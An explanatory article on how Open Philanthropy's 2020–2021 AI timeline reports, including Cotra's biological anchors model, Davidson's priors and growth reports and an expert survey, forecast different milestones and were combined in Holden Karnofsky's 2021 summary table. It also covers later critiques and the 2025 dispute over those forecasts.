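# How Open Philanthropy's 2020–2021 AI timeline reports, which forecast different milestones, were combined

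## What Open Philanthropy set out to forecast

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced stage. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, wrote five long reports that bear on this question. The reports differ in method and in what they forecast. One concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Another concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Two deal with the growth of the world economy, and one with the computing power of the human brain. In September 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who headed the organisation, put several of the results into one table, alongside a survey of AI researchers, as different angles on a single question.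 How much the results support one another depends on how the forecast events are related.

### Why a grantmaker wanted a date

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By the time it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. It chooses causes before it chooses grants. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it compares causes by how many individuals they affect and how deeply, how little money they already attract, and how much additional money could achieve.

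When advanced AI might arrive affects that comparison. In 2016, when the organisation was about to make AI risk a major priority, Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the technology could do catastrophic harm through misuse or accident. He also argued that even a 20-year window should count as urgent for a philanthropist, since philanthropy often works by helping fields and institutions grow, which is slow. He wrote that the cause would still have made the list if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, but with a lower priority. The date also affected whether early work could be useful at all. Karnofsky had once given weight to the argument that today's technical safety research would be irrelevant by the time it was needed, because AI methods would have changed. That argument is weaker if the research might be needed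 in only 20 years.

Open Philanthropy had the same motive five years later. Davidson (2021) wrote in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that a working timeline helps it set priorities between causes. For this purpose, the size of AI's effect on the world mattered more than the exact kind of machine that produced it.

### The 2016 definition of transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term twice. The rough definition is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one counts anything that fits one or more of these descriptions:

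- AI able to do, without human help, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology, which people later widely credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI able to do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, or both.
- Technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

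Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one.

The milestone was deliberately broad because Karnofsky wanted to include systems that lack many human abilities but still change the world. Earlier terms such as AGI and "high-level machine intelligence" focus attention on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general, a point that *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also makes. A program that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify even if it were useless at most other jobs. Karnofsky added that his view of the timing relied on there being many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which would not require copying most of what the brain does. The probability of this milestone is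 therefore the probability that at least one of several things happens, which should be higher than the probability of any one of them.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who met the rough definition of the term misunderstood it unless they already knew the organisation's work. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. This is in slight tension with Karnofsky's 2016 post, which gave a speed-up of science comparable to the Scientific Revolution as one example of what might qualify. Even within the organisation, then,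 how large a change had to be to count as transformative was open to some interpretation.

### The 10% estimate and the year 2036

In the same 2016 post, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this estimate moderately robust, and said he was highly confident that it would still be at least 1% after a maximally thorough investigation.

Karnofsky based the estimate partly on surveys of experts and trends in computer hardware, but he gave much more weight to long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other researchers were drawing up a list of the core unsolved problems in AI. Karnofsky thought the list did not look especially long, and he saw no item on it that clearly required decades of trial and error. He acknowledged that the advisers were close friends of his and early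 in their careers, and that the conversations were undocumented, and he did not expect the post to convince outsiders. Still, he thought the figure reflected more than a refusal to rule things out. For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

Muehlhauser restated Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, which covered the next 20 years, as a chance of at least 10% by 2036. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, forecast up to the end of 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's, which he quoted as "more than" 10%. But Davidson forecast AGI rather than transformative AI, so comparing the two forecasts requires some view of how those milestones are related.

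### The later reports and the outside survey

In order of appearance, the later work was as follows.

- June 2020: Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a growth model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. His milestone is the year in which output in the model runs off to infinity.
- September 2020: Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used evidence from neuroscience to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. He forecast no date.
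- 2020: Ajeya Cotra's draft report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and when that much would be affordable. Her milestone is transformative AI, which she tied to growth in world output of about 20–30% a year.
- March 2021: Davidson estimated a starting probability from the time and effort already spent on AI research without success, and from the record of comparable technologies. His milestone is AGI.
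- June 2021: Davidson used economic history and growth theory to assess whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. His milestone is that rate of growth.

The outside source is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in 2016 and published in 2017. They asked AI researchers when machines would reach high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Open Philanthropy did not choose these milestones.

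Carlsmith's work belongs in the list because Cotra built on it. A computer fast enough to run a brain-like program is no use without the program, and Carlsmith warned in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that creating or training such a system is a substantial further challenge. Cotra's report examines the cost of that training.

### Capability milestones and impact milestones

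These events are either capability milestones, defined by what AI systems can do, or impact milestones, defined by what happens to the world. AGI and high-level machine intelligence are capability milestones, while world economic growth of 30% a year is an impact milestone. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* classes transformative AI as an impact milestone because the term refers to effects on humanity rather than specific abilities.

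The 2016 rough definition describes transformative AI by its effects, but the detailed one uses both effects and abilities. Under the detailed definition, a system that could do most of the world's jobs at human cost would count as transformative even if nobody had yet put it to work, while a surveillance technology would count only if it drove a historic transition. Usage has also varied since then. Open Philanthropy (2024) introduced transformative AI in terms of an ability, matching or surpassing human intelligence.

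In a footnote, Muehlhauser explained that developments in AI might more or less "lock in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution within the forecast period, though Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the impact to be visible by then. He compared this to the industrial revolution itself, whose effects may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come. On this reading, the forecast date is when the outcome is settled, which might be long before it appears in economic statistics.

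The two groups are easy to confuse. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) cited Cotra's figure of about 80% by 2100 as the probability of "human-level AI", and later in the same post as the probability of AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year. He acknowledged in a note that definitions of human-level AI differ slightly between the forecasts he cited. But the difference between human-level AI and a tenfold rise in growth is more than slight, and Davidson himself treated whether one would lead to the other as a separate uncertainty, putting the chance that explosive growth would follow human-level AI at more than one third.

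### Reading "50% by 2060"

Nearly all of these forecasts are cumulative probabilities. "50% by 2060" means an even chance that the event happens in or before 2060, not that 2060 is the most likely year.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. By subtraction, that means a 40% chance that it happens from 2037 to 2060, a 20% chance from 2061 to 2100, and a 30% chance that it happens later or never. The probability that an event has happened by a given date can only rise or stay level as the date gets later, so a forecast of 10% by 2036 and another of 50% by 2060 may be consistent.

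The figures also depend on when the forecaster made them. Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 assumes that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, so it covers 16 years, while Karnofsky's forecast covered 20. Davidson's figures express his "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", so two careful people can give different numbers based on the same evidence.

### When one forecast bounds another

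Probabilities for different milestones can still be compared when one event cannot happen without the other. If reaching milestone A guarantees that milestone B has been reached, then for any date t:

P(B by t) ≥ P(A by t)

Suppose a train from London to Edinburgh always runs through York. If it has a 70% chance of reaching Edinburgh by six o'clock, it must have at least a 70% chance of passing York by then, because it can't reach Edinburgh without passing York first. The chance for York may well be higher, since at six the train could be between York and Edinburgh.

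The inequality sets an upper limit but no lower limit. If a train has a 90% chance of passing York by six, its chance of reaching Edinburgh by six is at most 90%, and could be zero if the line were closed further north. Forecasting when it will reach Edinburgh also requires knowing how long the rest of the journey takes and how likely the train is to break down on the way. Turning a forecast of a capability into a forecast of its effects requires the equivalent of both.

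The minimum probability for B is also lower when A makes B likely but doesn't guarantee it. If A has a 50% chance of happening by some date, and B would have happened by then in 90% of those cases, the minimum for B is 45% instead of 50%.

Karnofsky had already reasoned this way in 2016. The survey he considered most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked prominent researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034, both within his 20 years. He considered that milestone mostly more restrictive than transformative AI, so he could take the answers as support for a probability of at least 10% for transformative AI too. He had serious reservations about the survey, chiefly that the researchers' answers were off-the-cuff, and he claimed only that such a machine would "likely (though not definitely)"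 meet his rough definition. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In their later survey, Grace and colleagues used the same name for a much harder milestone, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the answers to the two surveys are not interchangeable.

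## The 2021 summary that set the forecasts side by side

In 2021 Karnofsky again compared forecasts of different milestones, this time in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. The series argued that this century could be the most important in history. Four of the posts summarise hundreds of pages of technical reports, many of them from Open Philanthropy. He introduced these four as an attempt to forecast a single number, the year by which somebody will have developed transformative AI. *AI Timelines*, from September 2021, gathers the results into one table and gives his own probabilities.

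### PASTA

In the series, Karnofsky mostly defined transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", a simpler definition than the two he had written in 2016. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes a more concrete kind of AI that he thought could have this effect, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

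PASTA could be a group of AI systems rather than a single one. Karnofsky imagined some that write papers, others that design or criticise blueprints, and others that manage the work or judge its quality. Companies might build them at different times and for different customers. PASTA would exist once some set of them could do everything in science and technology that used to require a person, even if no one had launched it as a single product.

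Karnofsky expected large effects because research depends on human minds and the number of people grows slowly, whereas PASTA systems could copy themselves. If they were good at finding ways to make more PASTA systems, the copies would do still more research. He preferred this milestone to AGI because he thought the debate over AGI carried "unnecessary baggage" and something narrower would be enough for his argument. PASTA is defined by its capabilities, so reaching it would not by definition transform the world, though Karnofsky argued that it could.

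### The six rows

Karnofsky's table has six rows under two headings, "Probability estimates for transformative AI" and "Angles on the burden of proof". The version below adds a column for the event each source addressed.

| Heading | Angle | Event in the source | Karnofsky's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability estimate | Survey of AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | About 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060, 70% by 2100 |
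| Probability estimate | Biological anchors | Transformative AI | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, about 80% by 2100 |
| Burden of proof | Whether any given century is likely to be the most important | No dated event | There are many reasons to think this century special, even before considering AI |
| Burden of proof | Davidson's priors report | AGI | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 |
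| Burden of proof | Economic history and growth models | World growth above 30% a year | Projecting the past forward implies 2043 to 2065; economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century |
| Burden of proof | Past predictions about AI | No dated event | Hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, and people commonly exaggerate how great it was |

The original wording obscures some of the differences between events. The survey appears under a heading about transformative AI. In the row for Davidson's report, the question is how long people have been trying to build "transformative AI", although the report was about AGI. The dates 2043 to 2065 are also a different kind of figure, because they come from Roodman's extrapolation of world output and have no probability attached.

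Karnofsky noted that Grace and colleagues got much later dates from a minority of their respondents, who were asked slightly different questions, but he did not give those dates.

He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He did not say how much weight he gave each row. An equal average of the three rows with percentages, using Cotra's 50% by 2055 as the 2060 figure, is about 13% by 2036, 38% by 2060 and 57% by 2100. His numbers for 2060 and 2100 are well above that average and close to those from the survey and biological anchors, so he evidently did not give Davidson's figures equal weight.

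### What the burden of proof meant

One heading covers how likely transformative AI is by a given date, and the other covers how much evidence anyone should demand before believing a forecast such as "50% by 2060". Many people find such claims so extraordinary that ordinary evidence seems too weak to support them. The four lower rows address that reaction.

Davidson's priors report gives a starting probability, which he called a semi-informative prior, to use before looking at what AI systems can do. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after seeing evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by a factor for how strongly the evidence favours the claim. A probability of 13% means odds of about 0.15 to 1, so evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 7 would raise it to 50%. Someone who started at 1% would need a factor of 99 to reach 50%. Davidson's AGI and Karnofsky's transformative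 AI are different events, but treating them as one here shows why a modest prior could still help Karnofsky's case.

Karnofsky similarly concluded that the early arrival of AI should not be too surprising, because its history is short and investment in it is growing rapidly. A sceptic could instead emphasise that the same prior gives an 80% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never.

The growth row also bears on an objection to Cotra's forecast, which she tied to growth of 20–30% a year. If economists had strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100, her forecast would have to be wrong. Davidson found no such grounds. His finding removes this objection to her probability of 80%, but it would equally remove it for a probability of 30%.

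### The footnote on milestones

Karnofsky dealt with the differences between the events in a footnote to the survey row. He acknowledged that the survey probabilities were technically for "human-level machine intelligence", and that the chart "simplifies matters by presenting one unified set of probabilities". He wrote that, in general, all of the probabilities refer to "something at least as capable as PASTA", so they should be underestimates of the probability of PASTA, though he did not think this was "a major issue".

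The reasoning is the same as in the train to Edinburgh example. If a milestone requires everything that PASTA can do, then its probability by any date is a minimum for PASTA's. Whether that holds for every row depends on the exact definitions. Even if it does, a minimum of 50% is compatible with a true probability of 55% or 90%. Karnofsky's best estimate of "about 50%" required the gap between the minimums and the true probabilities to be small, so the estimate depends heavily on his remark that this was not a major issue.

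His conclusion was about transformative AI, so he also had to connect PASTA to it. He did so elsewhere in the series, where he described his three figures as the chance of "something PASTA-like enough to qualify" as transformative AI.

The table's footnote used the term "human-level", but the survey's term was "high-level". A reader pointed out the same mistake in another post in the series and explained that the survey's definition was more demanding. Karnofsky corrected that post but not the footnote.

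### What Karnofsky claimed about expert opinion

Karnofsky wrote that no expert consensus contradicted or supported his claims, because no field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive. He thought it would be a mistake to rely only on AI researchers, and compared this to asking solar power companies, which know only part of the picture, to forecast climate change.

Karnofsky pointed to outside review of the individual reports. Machine learning researchers had reviewed Cotra's report, economists had reviewed Davidson's report on growth, and academics who study probability or related topics had reviewed Davidson's prior. Carlsmith's report drew on more than 20 conversations with experts. Nobody had reviewed Roodman's report, although much of its analysis reappears in Davidson's report on growth. Some reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points. The reviewers were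 experts in the subjects of the individual reports, but Karnofsky himself made the step from the reports to a single set of probabilities. He disclosed that he was co-chief executive of the organisation that had produced many of the reports.

### Davidson's "human-level AI"

Three months earlier, Davidson had drawn fewer distinctions when he combined the forecasts. In his June 2021 post for Open Philanthropy, he presented Cotra's 80% as a figure for "human-level AI" and gave his own central estimate of about 20% in the same paragraph. He then called these probabilities "consistent with the predictions of AI practitioners", referring to the survey by Grace and colleagues.

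It is hard to see how the three figures are consistent. Karnofsky read the survey as about 70% by 2100. If they all describe the same event, Davidson's 20% conflicts sharply with the other two. The conflict goes away if Davidson's figure is only a starting point that further evidence should raise, which is how Karnofsky later used it. It might also shrink if the events are different enough, though Davidson considered the definitions only slightly different. In the paragraph itself, he explained only that he had taken a different approach.

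He was more careful about the step from AI to growth. He put the chance that AI drives explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He got this figure roughly by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough by a chance of more than one third that explosive growth then follows. He also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years, which is slower than today. Karnofsky's table contains none of these probabilities. It gives Roodman's dates rather than the chance of a tenfold rise in growth.

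### Complaints that the milestones were vague

Some readers doubted that the event was defined clearly enough to forecast. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that many things could count as a "qualitatively different future", and that comparing it to the Industrial Revolution hardly helps. The commenter estimated that the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Much of the later growth required computer software, so one could argue that existing software already meets the definition.

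Cotra's version, a tenfold rise in the growth rate, is easier to measure. The commenter objected that if growth sped up for several reasons at once, it would be unclear how much of the increase was due to software. A more serious objection was that AI could remake society without any such rise. Even if the economy grew at 1% a year for 150 years, AI might change the world in the ways people worry about most, for example by locking in bad values. The definition of PASTA does not specify how large the speed-up has to be. Science could go from 90% to 99% automated over several years while the economy grew at its usual pace.

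Cotra had already conceded part of this in a May 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She explained that the definition was meant to capture AI's impact on the world while leaving everything else open, and that it had the "drawback of lack of concreteness".

Karnofsky agreed with the commenter that "transformative AI" was a vague term, unsuitable for questions put to superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). But he knew of no better way to point at something he considered important. He liked Cotra's fuller definition, partly because a footnote allows for AI that is transformative without having the predicted effect on growth. He also believed that enough automation would make science progress faster than ever before, though he admitted that the series did not prove this rigorously. The commenter, still unsatisfied, asked why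 a concept unsuitable for clearly resolvable forecasts was suitable for forecasting a year.

This criticism applies more to Karnofsky's conclusion than to the rows above it. High-level machine intelligence and growth of 30% a year are both fairly well defined. Much of the vagueness comes from the common label, and a loose enough label can make forecasts of different things seem to agree.

### The 2022 red-teaming exercise

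In 2022 a group of readers examined the table in a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for faults in an argument. The table linked to nine pieces, and the group studied the three that gave probabilities by year. They read the survey as giving 25% by 2036, 49% by 2060 and 69% by 2100; Cotra's report as giving 18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100; and Davidson's as giving 8% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. They judged that Karnofsky had summarised all three accurately. He had put Cotra's 50% date at 2055, while they put it at 2050. A commenter pointed out that this difference comes from rounding, since the median in Cotra's spreadsheet is 2053.

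The group also noted that Cotra thought anything from about 2% to 45% by 2036 could be defensible, as could a median from about 2040 to 2090. Karnofsky's table omits these ranges and gives only her central view.

They then fitted smooth curves to each source's figures for 2036 and 2100 and combined the curves in several ways. The combined curves gave 8–19% by 2036, 27–41% by 2060 and 74–80% by 2100, and the group concluded that Karnofsky's forecast was in line with his sources. However, his 50% for 2060 is higher than any of their curves, which reach 42% at most by that year. The curves are also lower than the sources' own forecasts. They give 41% or 42% by 2060 for the survey, which gave 49%, and about 40% by 2060 for Cotra, who gave 50% by 2050. The gap between Karnofsky's forecast and the curves therefore probably comes from the curve-fitting, which the group offered mainly as a sense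 check, and not from his judgement.

To combine the curves, the group also treated all three sources as forecasts of the year of transformative AI, though only Cotra had forecast that. They counted Davidson's prior as one more estimate, whereas Karnofsky had discussed it under the heading of burden of proof.

The group mostly accepted Karnofsky's claim that the rows understate the probability of PASTA, but they wanted a reason to think this didn't matter, since PASTA might come much sooner than the milestones in the reports. They also asked for a more concrete definition of transformative AI and an explanation of how much weight each source received. Six of the nine linked pieces were Open Philanthropy's own, and the group suggested consulting more outside work. Overall, they found the forecast reasonable.

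### The 2025 dispute over past timelines

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had held bad beliefs about AI timelines, that these beliefs controlled funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that Open Philanthropy had funded. His main example on timelines was Cotra's report, which he described as putting the median date for AGI 30 years away. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had been able to direct substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

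Yudkowsky did not accept a 10% chance by 2036 as a defence. He compared giving that estimate to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing, while others try to fill the lifeboats, that expert analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

Others thought the median was the wrong number to argue about. In a related exchange, a friend of Cotra's said that people's timelines look further apart when compared by their medians than by their probabilities for a particular date. The friend said Cotra had given a probability of about 15% by 2036. Another participant compared this to life expectancy. The median 52-year-old American woman in 1990 would live about 30 more years, but 5% of such women died by the age of 67. Likewise, a forecast with a median of 2050 gives some probability to a much earlier date, and an organisation can plan for that possibility.

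In his reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Karnofsky wrote that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed "plenty to motivate urgent action". While overseeing Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, he had spent considerable time on what it should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He thought people could make good decisions with mediocre predictions, much as a trader can decide whether to buy a stock without a full probability distribution for its price. He now put the chance above 50% by about 2031, and acknowledged that his earlier timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been.

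Others replied that the organisation had no single timeline. One person who had known its thinking agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary for 2020, if one had to pick a number. But of its reports, only Cotra's gave that figure. Davidson's prior implied a much later date, and a report he wrote afterwards, on how growing computing power might speed up AI development, implied a much earlier one. Another reply said that many staff had medians under 30 years, and that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines, which staff thought were easier to influence.

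Yudkowsky had also criticised "Oxford EA", meaning effective altruists based in Oxford. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, replied with figures from an exercise he ran in 2017 with staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. The eight median dates for AGI he reported ranged from 2024 to 2079, and their median was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that people close to Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report gave.

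Much of this evidence is recollection, some of it from people whose judgement was being criticised. Karnofsky's 2016 post, which tied the cause's high priority to the chance of transformative AI arriving soon, is better evidence because he wrote it long before the dispute. But it doesn't show how staff chose individual grants in later years. Yudkowsky still maintained that Cotra's estimate had guided the organisation.

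Participants in the dispute also confused different milestones. Matthew Barnett, another participant, pointed out that Cotra had forecast transformative AI, which is a high standard. The software would have to be capable enough to more than double the world economy within about four years if people used it wherever it was profitable. Barnett still considered a median of around 2050 reasonable for transformative AI, and put his own at about 2045. Yudkowsky had presented her date as a forecast of AGI, and some of his opponents also substituted AGI for transformative AI. Cotra's friend wrote of her 15% chance of "AGI", and Karnofsky, whose published figures were for transformative AI, wrote in his reply of a 10–50% chance of "AGI by 2036". Someone who expects a long delay between AGI and a tenfold rise in growth could accept Cotra's median and still expect AGI many years before 2050.

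## The compute model of biological anchors, which forecasts transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the report behind the biological anchors row of Karnofsky's table and shared it as a draft in September 2020. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". A year later, Karnofsky called her report the forecast he found most informative about transformative AI.

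The basic idea goes back at least to 1988, when the AI scientist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, projected when computers would match it, and forecast human-level AI by 2010. Scott Alexander tells the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Computers reached Moravec's target in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra explains this by saying that such forecasts counted only the computation needed to run a brain-like program and left out the far greater amount needed to train it.

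### The definition and its condition

Cotra measured transformative AI by a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. In her AXRP interview, she described an economy that doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25, which means growing about 32% a year. This is slightly above the 20–30% that Davidson quoted from her draft. Matthew Barnett's version, in which the economy more than doubles within about four years, requires about 19%.

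A condition in Cotra's definition matters more than these differences. Her calculation concerns a "transformative model", a single trained model that would bring about the transition "if many copies of it were deployed everywhere". Barnett's phrase about people using the software wherever it was profitable has the same effect. A model can meet this definition before anyone has deployed it and before growth has changed. Cotra's milestone is therefore a capability, and the economic growth it would cause if deployed determines how much capability is enough. Davidson's shorter wording, AI that "drives" such growth, leaves out the condition.

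Cotra called transformative AI a "slightly broader" milestone than AGI. She pictured a virtual worker that could do whatever a human can do remotely, about as well, as fast and as cheaply. She believed such a worker would be transformative if it appeared in the economy of 2020, but that a somewhat less capable model might be too, even if it were superhuman at some tasks and had gaps elsewhere. In her calculation, allowing for this makes the required model about ten times smaller and brings the forecast forward by a few years.

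Otherwise the definition has little influence on the numbers. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 visual guide to the report, suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. If so, her dates are not precise enough to distinguish transformative AI from similar milestones, which would help explain why later writers called them dates for AGI.

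### Six estimates of the training cost

The model starts from Carlsmith's work on how much computation the brain does. A brain has about 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and Cotra's central estimate assumes one to ten arithmetic operations (FLOP) per firing. That gives roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, though Carlsmith's range ran from 10^13 to 10^17.

Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the human brain. Human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. Eyes, for example, take fewer resources to make than cameras and record more detail. She guessed that machine learning in 2020 was about a hundred times worse than evolution's designs, then divided by ten because the model wouldn't need to match a person in every respect.

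How much computation it takes to train such a model is far less certain. Cotra used six estimates, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
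| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The weights for the short and long horizons are uncertain because Epoch AI reports them as 15% and 20%, while Astral Codex Ten reports 20% and 15%.

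The evolution figure multiplies about 10^16 seconds of animal history by 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 FLOP per second per animal, on the assumption that the average animal is a tiny worm. The lifetime figure starts from 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^15 FLOP per second over the roughly 10^9 seconds of growing up. Cotra raised this figure by several orders of magnitude, partly because machine learning systems have always needed more experience than people to learn a task. The unadjusted figure would also have implied that developers were already close to success in 2020.

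The three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, instead estimate training compute from the model's size and "horizon length", which is how long the model must act before its performance can be judged. A model of the required size would have about 10^15 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cotra extrapolated from existing systems to estimate that training it would take about 10^30 FLOP multiplied by the horizon length in seconds. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting each word, while a system learning StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first. Nobody knew what horizon a transformative model would need, and Cotra considered values from one second to decades.

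Cotra called the weights the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Giving all six anchors equal weight hardly changed the probability for the next 30 years, but it greatly changed the probability for the next five or ten. Her judgement mattered more in the near term, which Open Philanthropy cared about most.

### From an anchor to a year

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, so it makes a good example. The midpoint of its range is about nine hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds, which gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Three trends then bring the cost and the available money together:

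- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a ceiling that depends on the anchor.
- A dollar buys about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold.
- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest national economy.

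The table below applies these trends with a halving time of two and a half years for algorithms. For the spending cap, it assumes an economy of $20 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3% a year. It leaves out the ceiling on algorithmic progress.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the training run | Most anyone would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10^34 | 1 × 10^17 | $300,000 trillion | Just over $1 million |
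| 2030 | 2 × 10^33 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $1,200 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | 1 × 10^32 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $4.6 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2045 | 3 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^20 | $290 billion | $420 billion |

The lines cross in about 2044. The date would be later if algorithms hit their ceiling before then.

In this example, each tenfold change in the compute requirement moves the date by about two and a half years, or by about four once spending has reached its cap. Very large disagreements about the requirement therefore shift the date fairly modestly. When Alexander changed the weights, slowed the fall in hardware prices, sped up algorithmic progress and cut the spending cap by a factor of ten, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

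Cotra ran the calculation with a probability distribution for each anchor and combined the results. Epoch AI reports the combined probability of transformative AI as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### What the model puts in place of faster growth

The model estimates the year in which it becomes affordable to buy enough computation to train a transformative model. Using that year as a forecast of transformative AI requires three assumptions, all of which Cotra acknowledged.

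She forecast a single model that could do enough work to cause faster growth, rather than the growth itself. She thought a collection of different systems was more likely to cause that growth, as in the Industrial Revolution, but she could estimate the cost of a single training run. Several specialised systems might together transform the economy before any single model could, which would make her date too late. But she also assumed that people would deploy the model everywhere without delay, so faster growth could come well after the date she forecast.

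She then used a network's size and a horizon length to represent the ability to do that work, which assumes that a large enough network with enough practice would learn what is needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this assumption in a 2021 essay that Alexander summarises. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we understand so little about how either produces intelligence.

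One reply to Yudkowsky treats the anchors as upper limits. If evolution found the best possible algorithm, AI should match the brain once it has the same computation, and if evolution did not, AI could match it with less. This reply works well for the evolution anchor, which allows for repeating the whole search, but less well for the neural network anchors, because their totals depend on a guessed horizon. Karnofsky reported that technical reviewers found this part of the report the most contentious. In his example, a model that can write a good essay by repeatedly adding a good next sentence can train on sentences, which takes little compute, but training takes far more if the model can learn only by finishing whole essays and getting a verdict on each.

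Finally, Cotra used the date when training becomes affordable as the date when transformative AI exists. A developer with enough money might still lack the data or an environment for a model to practise in. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the question of how long training would take. A run of 10^30 FLOP on a machine that performs 10^20 per second would last about 300 years. Cotra replied that developers can often process most of the data in parallel, though she was less sure this would work for evolution or the longest horizons. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adapts her model and gives a median of 2036, but this date is for the computation being available, not for widespread deployment.

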